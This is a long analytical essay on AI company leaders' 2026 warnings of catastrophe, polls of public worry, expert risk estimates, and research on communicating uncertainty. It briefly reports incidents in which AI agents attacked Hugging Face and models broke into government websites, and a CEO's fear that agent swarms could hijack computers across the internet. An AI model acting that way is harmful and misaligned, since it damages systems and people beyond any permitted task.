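Algolia reassures its customers, but leaders of the largest AI companies have warned of catastrophe since 2023. In May of that year, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were among those who signed a one-sentence statement that Lennard (2026) quotes in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Critics suspect that such warnings are marketing. If the critics are right, a chief executive's alarm deserves about as little weight as a company's reassurance.

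### The warnings of 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI development.

On September 8, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives", and he denied that this was a "marketing stunt". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026).

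Four days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown because AI had started to speed up its own development and agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be a disaster, though far short of extinction. He committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and asked for limits that would bind its competitors too.

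*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported him within nine hours. The four men's statements are weaker evidence than four independent warnings would be, because three of the men were responding to the first. Musk's concern was not new, since he had signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a moratorium on more powerful AI systems.

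On November 30, Amodei proposed a law. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) lists its main elements, including independent audits, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help develop the next one, and government power to block training or releases. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies by keeping competitors out. He argued that big labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but makers of small custom models can't.

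### How a warning could pay

A warning may advertise how powerful a product is. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, jokes that a technology able to wipe out civilisation can surely handle your work emails. He doesn't accuse anyone of lying. He thinks the warnings help to sell AI whether or not the speakers intend it, and that the risks can also be real.

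Warnings may also attract investors. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America*, from March 2026, calls it an effective fundraising message to say that AI is dangerous and that perhaps only a few companies can build it safely. Anthropic had raised $30 billion the month before. But investors had more ordinary reasons to buy. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% in three months. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that talk of existential risk causes investment, and suggest that ChatGPT set off both the investment boom and the worry about existential risk. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which has an interest in that conclusion, but the burden of proof is on people who claim the link.

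The third possible benefit is political. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, published by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI executives talk about future dangers to make present ones, such as discrimination, look small and to make their companies look like the only ones able to control their creations. US tobacco executives, by contrast, answered evidence of harm in 1953 by asking for more research. He points out that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning in September 2023, praised US companies' voluntary rules moments later, and within months pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act.

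That sequence doesn't show that the warnings weakened the law, since companies also lobbied in more usual ways. Extinction headlines did not consistently distract readers from present harms in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, although politicians may react differently. Kayser-Bril's comparison with the nuclear industry is also a problem for his argument, because he notes that the industry always minimised the risk of catastrophe. If warning that a product could kill everyone were an obvious way to avoid regulation, it would be odd that no earlier industry had tried it.

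Sacks's version of the argument is harder to dismiss. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A slowdown that applies to every company helps whichever one is ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that his strategy of drawing competitors towards safer practices "works better if you are the leading company". He presents this as a real tension, because leading also accelerates the field. His claim about the leading company may well be true, but a company would also say this to justify staying ahead.

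He adds that with the right choices, people can make the risks "very small". His warning therefore includes a reassurance that favours careful developers, and he counts his own company among them. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, is more worried and rejects this reassurance. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, probably with an international agreement, and he wants AI research to pause as soon as possible.

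### What a warning costs

People who are frightened of AI are less likely to buy it. Axios cites a poll in which only 26% of US voters viewed AI positively, and reports that several chief executives privately feared a movement to ban it. By October, politicians who liked the industry were annoyed as well. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) quotes a letter in which Senator Bernie Moreno complained to Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary". After Coxon's posts, Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, which goes much further than a company hoping for convenient rules would want.

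These drawbacks are strong evidence against the idea that warnings sell AI to the public. They are weaker evidence against the idea that companies use warnings to seek regulatory capture, because a company that wants a particular law doesn't mind some public pressure for one. They also don't rule out that warnings help companies with investors, who may like a frightening product more than consumers do. But Lennard, a critic of the warnings, notes that AI shares fell during September's wave of alarm.

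Many people who warn about AI have no AI to sell. Swoboda and colleagues point out that academics, politicians and members of civil society also signed the 2023 statement. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google that year to speak more freely. Ball reports in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that Hubinger puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade above 10%, and that Hinton called this "not unreasonable".

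Ball thinks that the industry imposed the story that AI could cause human extinction, and that journalists defer too readily to the people who build AI. He is right that skill at building a system doesn't make someone a good forecaster of its effects. But the industry can't have invented the story, though it may have spread it, because Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which Ball also mentions, made the case in 2014, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

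### How far a warning should move a reader

Suppose a reader puts the chance of danger at 10%. As with reassurances, how far a warning should change that estimate depends on how much more often the company would issue it if it were true than if it were false. The percentages below are invented. The last row is for a reader who can't tell whether warnings hurt or help the company, so it averages the first two rows.

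| Effect of warnings on the company | Chance it warns if there is danger | Chance it warns if there is none | Reader's estimate after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| They cost it | 20% | 5% | 31% |
| They pay | 50% | 40% | 12% |
| Either, with equal probability | 35% | 22.5% | 15% |

The undecided reader ends up much closer to 12% than to 31% because companies that benefit from warnings issue more of them, so hearing a warning is evidence about the motive. In this example, the reader should go from 50% to about 86% sure that warnings benefit the company. A cynical reaction to a chief executive's alarm can therefore be good reasoning, as long as the reader discounts the warning without dismissing it.

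### Actions that cost something

A company's sacrifices are better evidence of what it believes than its warnings are, because a company that was only advertising would seldom give anything up. In September, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that a refusal would expose "another bid for regulatory capture". Kayser-Bril makes a similar complaint about the executives, Musk among them, who called for the 2023 moratorium and then ignored it. But a company that sincerely fears a race may also refuse to stop alone, because its competitors would carry on, so a refusal is weak evidence that its warnings are insincere.

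Jacob Coxon's warning is the clearest example of one that doesn't look like advertising. He said that he resigned two months before his stock options would have vested (Kanchwala, 2026, *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*). Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Someone who wanted to promote the company or get rich from it would have waited. His resignation is good evidence that he believes what he wrote, but he could still be wrong.

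Anthropic's own sacrifices are smaller. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But outsiders don't know the original schedule, and he revealed the delay less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut, too late to deter anyone who bought at the offering. The commitment to evaluators is more convincing because they could contradict the company.

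Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Waiting could be expensive, although falling share prices are also a reason to wait. His co-founder Greg Brockman's position is harder to interpret. On November 30, he and Altman called for shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, but Brockman also backs the political network that insists in its ads that America must lead the AI race.

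Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and that President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its technology. The refusal shows that Anthropic will sometimes give up revenue on principle, but because it concerned other issues, it is weaker evidence of whether the company believes its own warnings of catastrophe.

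A company's admissions about particular failures are useful evidence too, because saying that its model broke into a government website is less flattering than saying that its technology is powerful. Curi reports that Amodei attended a gathering with Trump in late September without disclosing safety incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites. The company told officials on October 8 and the public the next evening, a Friday. One official accused it of "hiding the ball". Anthropic says that it briefed the government once its reviews were complete. An advertiser would prefer not to publish such incidents, and Anthropic did publish them, but it was slower to report these failures than to warn about the industry's future.

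If warnings attract capital, a company should warn most strongly when it sells shares. Anthropic's prospectus, published in October, warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Madison Mills, 2026) reports that the prospectus's risk section is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Mowshowitz concluded from a close reading of the prospectus that Anthropic was playing down the danger to sound like a normal company. Both descriptions are fair, because the warning is extreme for a prospectus but mild compared with Amodei's own estimate, reported by Nolan, of a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity.

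Anthropic toned down its warnings for investors, which counts against the theory that doom attracts them. The softer wording is also awkward for Anthropic, because people buying its shares would presumably want to know that its chief executive thinks the chance is that high. In any case, the wording is weak evidence of sincerity, because lawyers write prospectuses partly to protect companies from being sued.

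### A self-serving warning can still be right

A company can profit from warning about a danger that is real, as sellers of burglar alarms do. Even in the row of the table where companies profit from warnings, a warning slightly raises the reader's estimate of the risk, and none of these critics has shown that it should lower it. It is a mistake to believe every warning, and also a mistake to conclude from the profit motive that AI is safe. The headline on Ball's essay, which states that we won't die from AI, makes the second mistake by basing a confident forecast on doubts about who is giving the warnings.

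Readers can also ignore the motive when a warning comes with reasons. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, so nobody has to take Amodei's word that it happened. His interests should count most against his forecast for the following 6 to 12 months, because it rests on his judgement and on knowledge of unreleased models that few outsiders share. He also worded it as a worry about what a swarm "could be capable of", so a year without such an attack wouldn't prove him wrong.

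### What the public makes of it

Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) collected spoken answers to open questions from 1,087 US adults in March and April. One question quoted Musk's claim that AI is a "fundamental existential risk" and asked whether people trusted him to manage it. Many took the warning seriously, but a majority did not trust him to manage the risk. Several brought up the contradiction of warning about AI while building it. A sizeable minority thought his intelligence and record made him better placed than most to do so.

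People can reasonably believe a man's warning and still not want him in charge, so this distrust doesn't show that they discounted it. The result also may not apply to other executives. People's opinions of Musk's chatbot, Grok, depended mostly on their opinions of Musk, and most respondents knew too little about the AI companies to tell them apart. People who can't distinguish Anthropic from its competitors can't adjust for its particular interests or sacrifices. Some did know about its dispute with the military once the survey described it, and supporters of both parties praised its refusal, so even that costly decision brought some good publicity.

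The survey also quoted an unnamed AI executive's prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. In response, 48% of respondents expressed fear or firm opposition to replacing workers with AI. No respondents saw the same prediction attributed to a professor or a trade union, so we can't tell how much the executive's position affected their answers. All of these answers came before the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation.

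Engagious's July focus groups, where warnings from company heads worked better on liberals than on conservatives, didn't compare speakers either. Researchers could attribute Amodei's forecast about hijacked computers to him, to a professor, to an employee who had given up stock options, or to nobody, and then ask participants how likely they think a catastrophe is. If people reason as the table suggests, attributing the forecast to the employee should shift their estimates more than attributing it to the chief executive, and telling them about the coming share sale should widen the gap.

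## Is the public too worried about AI catastrophe, or not worried enough?

In mid-September 2026, days after Coxon resigned and Amodei called for a slowdown, a Politico poll asked Americans about AI leaders who warn that AI could kill humanity. About half thought the leaders believed their warnings, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

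Whether the public is too worried depends on what a poll measures. The typical American's estimate of the chance of extinction from AI is somewhat higher than the typical expert's. But few Americans rank AI among their main political issues, and they think smaller AI disasters are less likely than experts do.

### Concern, possibility and probability

In September, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Besides the Politico poll, two others also asked about the end of humanity. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* includes one, and *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes the other, a survey of 3,008 registered voters.

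| Poll | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| The Express Tribune (Politico poll) | Risk that advanced AI destroys humanity | 63% moderate or higher, including 17% "almost certain" |
| YouGov | Concern that "a technology" will end the human race | 41% very or somewhat concerned |
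| Jain | Whether humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |

YouGov found 32 points less concern than Quinnipiac, even though its question covered every technology, including nuclear weapons, rather than AI alone. The wording probably explains part of the gap, because almost any powerful technology "could potentially threaten" survival, whereas saying that one *will* end the human race is a much stronger claim. About 14% of YouGov's respondents took neither side, compared with 2% of Quinnipiac's. Eileen Yam, a Pew researcher, told the careers-advice group 80,000 Hours that roughly a fifth of people choose "not sure" on some AI questions when Pew offers that option. The polls also had different samples and dates, which may also explain some of the gap.

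Being concerned about a disaster is different from expecting it. A passenger who learned that their plane had a 1% chance of crashing would be very concerned, but would still expect to land. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) treats Quinnipiac's 73% as the share who believe there is a risk to humanity's survival. That is a natural reading, but the 73% could include people who put the risk at 1% as well as people who put it at 90%. Some of the unconcerned may also believe there is a small risk.

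Some people may just be reporting how they feel about AI in general. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked how concerned people were about AI, without naming any danger, and 38% were very concerned. In September, 38% were very concerned about human survival. Extinction is only one of many possible worries about AI, so the September share should have been smaller, unless the events of the summer had raised it.

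The September question also doesn't specify how AI might threaten survival. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Atkinson's rebuttal of the myth about machines exterminating the human race therefore doesn't address the more common fear.

Questions about the speed of AI development measure worry about catastrophe even less directly. In a February Pew survey, 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). A majority also thought so in the AP-NORC poll that Ortutay and Sanders described in October. But someone worried about their job can want AI to slow down without ever having thought about extinction.

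Jain's poll suggests that believing AI is likely to cause extinction has little effect on a person's politics. Only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but left AI off their list, while about 2% thought it was likely and listed AI. So about 7% of the people who thought extinction likely made AI a priority, hardly more than among voters in general. The rest may think the danger is distant, or that no politician can do anything about it. Otherwise, they are either not worried enough by their own estimate or didn't really believe what they told the pollster.

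The 17% who told Politico's pollsters that the risk was "almost certain" are the most likely to be too worried. To go from 5% to 95%, a person would need evidence 361 times as likely if a catastrophe were coming than if it weren't, and no public evidence is close to that strong. But some of the 17% may not have meant it. Roser warns about online polls that anyone can join, one of which found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. Pew asked the same question of a randomly recruited panel and found 3%. Politico's poll ran online and could have the same problem if its sample came from volunteers.

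Surveys can avoid vague words such as "moderate" by asking for a number. In an earlier survey by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, the most common estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was about 1%, but the median was about 15%. So many Americans think extinction is very unlikely, and many others put the chance far higher.

People's estimates also depend on the answer format, as they did with AI Impacts' sliders and buttons. The organisers of the 2022 forecasting tournament also surveyed the public, and found that people gave very different answers when asked for odds, such as one in a thousand, instead of percentages. In a comment under Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one of them recalled that the size of the effect had surprised the team. A person who thinks the chance is negligible may well type 1%, the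 smallest whole number above zero, without meaning one in a hundred.

### Why there is no single expert estimate

In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to one question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%, and the mean was 16.2%. The public's median of 15% is three times the researchers' median but slightly below their mean. The comparison can therefore make the public look too worried or not worried enough, depending on which of the researchers' averages is used.

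To see how the two averages can differ so much, suppose ten experts answer 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 8, 20, 40 and 80%. Their median is 5% and their mean is 16.2%, as in the survey. The two most worried experts contribute 12 of the mean's 16.2 percentage points. The median would stay at 5% even if the most worried expert's answer changed from 80% to 99% or to 10%.

If you thought each of the ten experts was equally likely to have the right figure, the mean, 16.2%, would be the right probability for you to hold. But some experts have studied the question for years, and others may have picked a round number in a few seconds, so there's little reason to trust them equally. The median is less sensitive to careless answers, but it also ignores how worried a well-informed minority is, and neither average shows which experts have the best reasons.

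Both averages also depend on who replies. If the three most worried of these experts were twice as likely as the others to reply, the median would tend to be about 8% and the mean about 23%, even though nobody's opinion had changed. Choosing participants deliberately can have a much larger effect. In the Forecasting Research Institute's debate, the worried group ended at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%.

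In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a broader expert panel how likely AI is to directly cause a disaster that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of such a disaster by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. Comparing the public with this panel therefore requires an assumption about how fast AI will progress.

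Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report much higher figures in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In late 2025, they surveyed the 272 experts whose judgements they later compared with companies' disclosures. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read each other's reasons and can revise their answers over several rounds. Assuming no new safeguards, the experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. The figure for dangerous capabilities was 21.5% (95% interval 16.9 to 26.4).

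But in this study, an outcome counts as catastrophic if it causes more than a million deaths (about one in every eight thousand people alive), more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy. The network of hijacked computers that Amodei fears could qualify without killing anyone. The percentages are also means, so a worried minority can raise them a lot. Saeri and colleagues describe them as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. Reporting them as the chance of human extinction would badly mislead readers.

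The two expert panels' estimates are also hard to reconcile. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome and were independent, the chance of at least one would be 85%. The risks overlap, so the combined chance should be lower. But the median expert on the institute's panel gave at most a 25% chance that, by 2031, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The Delphi study includes gradual harms such as unemployment and reports means instead of medians, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, experts evidently disagree about the next five years as well as the next century.

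The public was less worried than the experts about these smaller events. It gave a 35% chance of one by 2050, compared with 62% for the median expert and 70% for the median superforecaster. But the public was more worried about extinction, with a median estimate of 15%, compared with 5% for researchers. These figures come from separate surveys, but one possible explanation is that people who haven't studied a question give middling answers, which are too low for likely events and too high for unlikely ones. If so, the public's 15% may reflect uncertainty more than fear of AI.

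### What a forecasting record can settle

Forecasts about AI progress can be checked, unlike forecasts of extinction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had taken a side in this debate, arguing in 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030. But he also marked himself down because his figures for AI's abilities at the end of 2026 were too low.

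Forecasters have sometimes predicted AI progress accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that one group's median forecast for 2025 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual result was 40.7%. The same group's forecast was 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill.

Todd's results weaken reassurances that rely on slow progress, as Atkinson's partly did. They don't settle how likely an AI catastrophe is, because that also depends on what happens once very capable AI exists. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 20% chance of superhuman AI this century, and a 5% chance that it would cause a catastrophe if it arrived. The overall chance of catastrophe is then 1%. If rapid progress persuades the sceptic to raise the 20% to 80%, the overall chance rises to 4%. Someone who makes the same revision but thinks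 superhuman AI would have a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe would go from 10% to 40%, which is still ten times the sceptic's estimate.

The 2022 tournament supported the same conclusion, since accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-term risk. The public expected slower AI progress than experts did but gave extinction a higher chance than the median researcher, so its fear of extinction probably doesn't come from an accurate picture of how fast AI is improving.

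Progress can still be relevant evidence, because optimists and pessimists on the institute's panel of forecasters agreed that faster progress raises the risk by giving society less time to adapt. Anyone who now expects rapid progress should therefore give more weight to the panel's 10% estimate than to its 2% estimate.

### Differences between groups and countries

The political gap is widest on questions about strong concern. In Politico's poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, compared with 60% of Trump voters. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats called AI's risks very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. In October 2025, the University of Wisconsin–Madison found that AI wasn't a polarised issue. The questions differ, but YouGov's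 24-point gap suggests that this may be changing.

Young Americans' views of AI have worsened especially fast. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of 18-to-29-year-olds who think AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. This is some evidence against the idea that familiarity with AI reduces fear of it, because young adults use AI more than older people do.

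In Quinnipiac's March poll, half of those who felt they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who felt they knew hardly anything. This suggests that ignorance isn't the main cause of concern, although myth lists are based on the assumption that people worry about AI because they misunderstand it. The poll doesn't show that learning about AI causes concern, because people may overrate their own knowledge, and worried people may read more about AI.

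Americans' views on AI are not typical of the world. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports a Gallup survey in which more adults felt positive than negative about AI in 34 of 37 countries. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) notes that people in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to fear more for the future.

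People elsewhere may still worry about catastrophe. GZERO Media (2026) describes a poll covering rich and emerging economies, including India, Nigeria and Brazil, in which loss of human control over advanced AI was among the most common fears. Someone can enjoy using a chatbot and still fear what later AI systems might do, so a survey about feelings towards AI is a poor guide to how likely people in a country think a catastrophe is.

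### What the trend shows about reassurance

General concern about AI rose between 2025 and 2026 in two of three American series. The Pew Research Center (2026) series hardly moved.

| Share of US adults | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew Research Center) | 52% | 50% | 52% |
| AI does more harm than good to society (Gallup) | 40% | 31% | 39% |
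| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | – | 44% | 55% in March, 53% in September |

The answer options explain some of the differences between the rows. Gallup let people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did, which left only 9% who said it does more good. Quinnipiac reported only those who expected more good, those who expected more harm and those with no opinion, and 34% expected more good. Changes within a series are therefore more informative than differences between series. In Pew's series, the big rise came between 2022 and 2023, from 38% to 52%, soon after ChatGPT appeared.

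The industry's political network began raising money in August 2025 and spent heavily while public concern was at or near its highest recorded levels in Gallup and Quinnipiac polls. If the network's reassurances had a large effect and nothing else had changed, concern should have fallen. The trend is therefore evidence against a large net calming effect on general attitudes.

Gallup's eight-point rise can't show what people would have thought without the ads. News and personal experience might have added eight points while the ads did nothing, or added twenty while the ads took away twelve. Since the ads were mostly about data centres, jobs and candidates, even a successful campaign might have left beliefs about catastrophe unchanged.

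The same reasoning applies to alarm. Between Quinnipiac's March and September polls, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Coxon's warning went viral, and Amodei called for a slowdown. Yet the share of respondents who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives went from 55% to 53%, well within the margin of error. Warnings about extinction may have changed beliefs about extinction without changing what people expect in daily life, but Quinnipiac reported no earlier results to compare with those from its question about human survival.

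Researchers could estimate what the ads changed by surveying neighbouring towns in different television markets before and after a campaign. Such towns often get similar news but see different commercials. Researchers would need to ask people for the probability of extinction as well as their concern about AI, because an ad about electricity bills might calm people about data centres without changing how likely they think a catastrophe is.

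## Which ways of communicating improve calibration?

Some Americans are almost certain that AI will destroy humanity, and others put the chance near zero. A message that pushed everyone in the same direction would bring some closer to what the evidence supports and push others further from it. To improve calibration, a message has to give people reasons to change their estimates by different amounts, depending on where they start.

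Researchers have tested several practices that might improve calibration, but they have mostly measured whether people trusted a message, understood it or resisted it. A message can do better on any of these measures without making people's beliefs more accurate. Only one of the experiments, a long debate between forecasters, concerned AI catastrophe, so applying the other results to it is an inference.

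### Numbers with ranges

Writers often fear that readers will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 1,122 people, who read a short text containing an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the UK. Some texts added a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000). Others added only that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Participants answered on seven-point scales.

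| Text | How uncertain the number seemed | Trust in the number | Trust in the writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number only | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Number with a range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Number with "some uncertainty" | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made the number seem less certain but had no significant effect on trust, whereas the vague sentence lowered trust in the number by one point. The vague sentence probably also made people doubt the number too much. The unemployment range was only about 5% either way, but readers who weren't given it had to imagine one.

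The result also held outside the laboratory. On the BBC News website, 1,531 readers rated an article that gave the unemployment rate as 3.9%. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" made the figure seem slightly less certain and did not reduce trust. Adding only the word "estimated" did not detectably change how certain the figure seemed, so this common hedge may do almost nothing to convey uncertainty.

Good calibration also requires that a wide range cause more doubt than a narrow one. In another experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range, which made no significant difference to how uncertain people thought the number was. People noticed that there was a range but apparently couldn't tell whether it was wide.

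Those texts were about the present, but Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, also tested a forecast. In May 2020, they told some people in the UK to expect about 591 COVID-19 deaths a day in the following week. Adding the range, 371 to 1,081, did not lower trust, but it did not make the forecast seem more uncertain either (3.94 with the range, 3.99 without). People may already have assumed that forecasts are uncertain. Still, a range whose top is almost three times its bottom should have made the forecast seem at least slightly more uncertain.

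A company could therefore write that estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe run from 0.1% to 20% without losing much credibility, but many readers might not grasp how wide that range is. Adding that the highest estimate is 200 times the lowest would help. Readers also need to know that the range reflects disagreement between people, because it looks like the margin of error on an unemployment figure.

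### Words such as "unlikely"

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, defines its probability terms with numbers. "Very unlikely" means a chance below 10%, and "very likely" means one above 90%. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a survey by Budescu and his colleagues of whether the public understands these terms as intended. The survey drew almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. People read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated what probability the writers meant. One group could look up the definitions in a table, and the other saw the numbers beside the words.

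In every sample, people thought the IPCC's probability terms meant something closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, most people took "very likely" to mean about 70%. Putting numbers beside the words helped. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, report that 40% of answers then matched the IPCC's definitions, compared with 27% when people had only a link to the table of definitions, which they opened about one time in eight.

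Wintle and colleagues ran a similar test with 924 people and sentences from US intelligence reports. When the sentences included numbers in brackets, such as "very unlikely (5–20%)", the ranges people gave overlapped with the official ones by 66% on average, compared with 32% without numbers. A linked table and a pop-up box helped much less than brackets.

Some of this improvement may come from copying, since a reader who sees "5–20%" can repeat it. Numbers in brackets therefore help readers understand what the writer believes, whether or not the writer is right. Even with the numbers, most answers in Budescu's survey fell outside the IPCC's range. According to Verma, Howgego and Padma, he suspected that people's own views of the climate had influenced their answers.

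Low probabilities matter most in a debate about AI catastrophe, and words convey them badly. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* notes that people tend to overestimate low probabilities given in words and underestimate high ones. A company that calls extinction "very unlikely" may therefore worry readers more than it intends, and a campaigner who calls it "very likely" may worry them less than intended.

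Phrases like "very unlikely" are also too coarse. The IPCC's definition of "very unlikely" covers both the median AI researcher's estimate of 5% and sceptical forecasters' estimate of 0.12%, both from 2023, although the first is about 40 times the second. Definitions also differ between institutions, so a 2% chance is "very unlikely" for the IPCC but too low for that phrase in a US intelligence report.

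### Balanced evidence and one-sided persuasion

A persuasive text can win more support than a balanced one even when readers trust it less. *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) compared two texts about building a nuclear power station in the UK. One presented arguments for building it, taken from government documents. The other also covered the drawbacks, the uncertainties, the quality of the evidence and some common misunderstandings. The 1,034 participants rated the balanced text as more trustworthy (4.92 against 4.70 out of seven), and its producers too (4.63 against 4.35). But those who read the persuasive text were more in favour of the power station.

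Support was higher among people who read the persuasive text. The balanced text probably did better at bringing readers' views in line with the evidence, because the persuasive text left out reasons against building. But Kerr and colleagues can't confirm this, because they didn't test whether readers had a more accurate idea of the risks. They also had no group that read nothing, so they couldn't tell which text had changed people's minds.

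A similar experiment in the same paper, with 1,959 people, compared balanced and persuasive texts about COVID-19 vaccines and found no overall difference in trust or in plans to get vaccinated. In both experiments, people who were sceptical at the start found the balanced text more trustworthy. The most enthusiastic supporters of vaccines, about 14% of the sample, trusted the persuasive text slightly more.

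A company that wants anxious readers to believe it might therefore do better with a balanced entry than with a myth label. However, both persuasive texts in these experiments argued in favor of something, and no group read a one-sided warning, so we can't tell from these results whether an advocacy group would gain as much from a balanced text.

"Balanced" is also a loose description, because a writer can present both sides and still favor one. The two-sided messages from AI Impacts and from Battiston and colleagues shifted people's views in opposite directions.

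### Showing what experts think

Journalists often try to be fair by quoting one expert on each side, but this can hide a large majority. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether giving readers the full count of opinions prevents this. He showed people how a panel of economists had voted on one of four statements. The panel largely agreed on some statements, such as that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules, which 93% accepted and 2% rejected. It was split on whether a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, with 38% agreeing and 36% disagreeing.

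Some participants also read a comment from one economist on each side. Among the 393 people in the analysis, those who read the comments saw less difference between the lopsided votes and the close ones, even though the exact percentages were on the same screen. The comments mainly made people see less agreement on the issues where it was strong. They also made people less likely to think there was enough agreement on those issues to guide policy.

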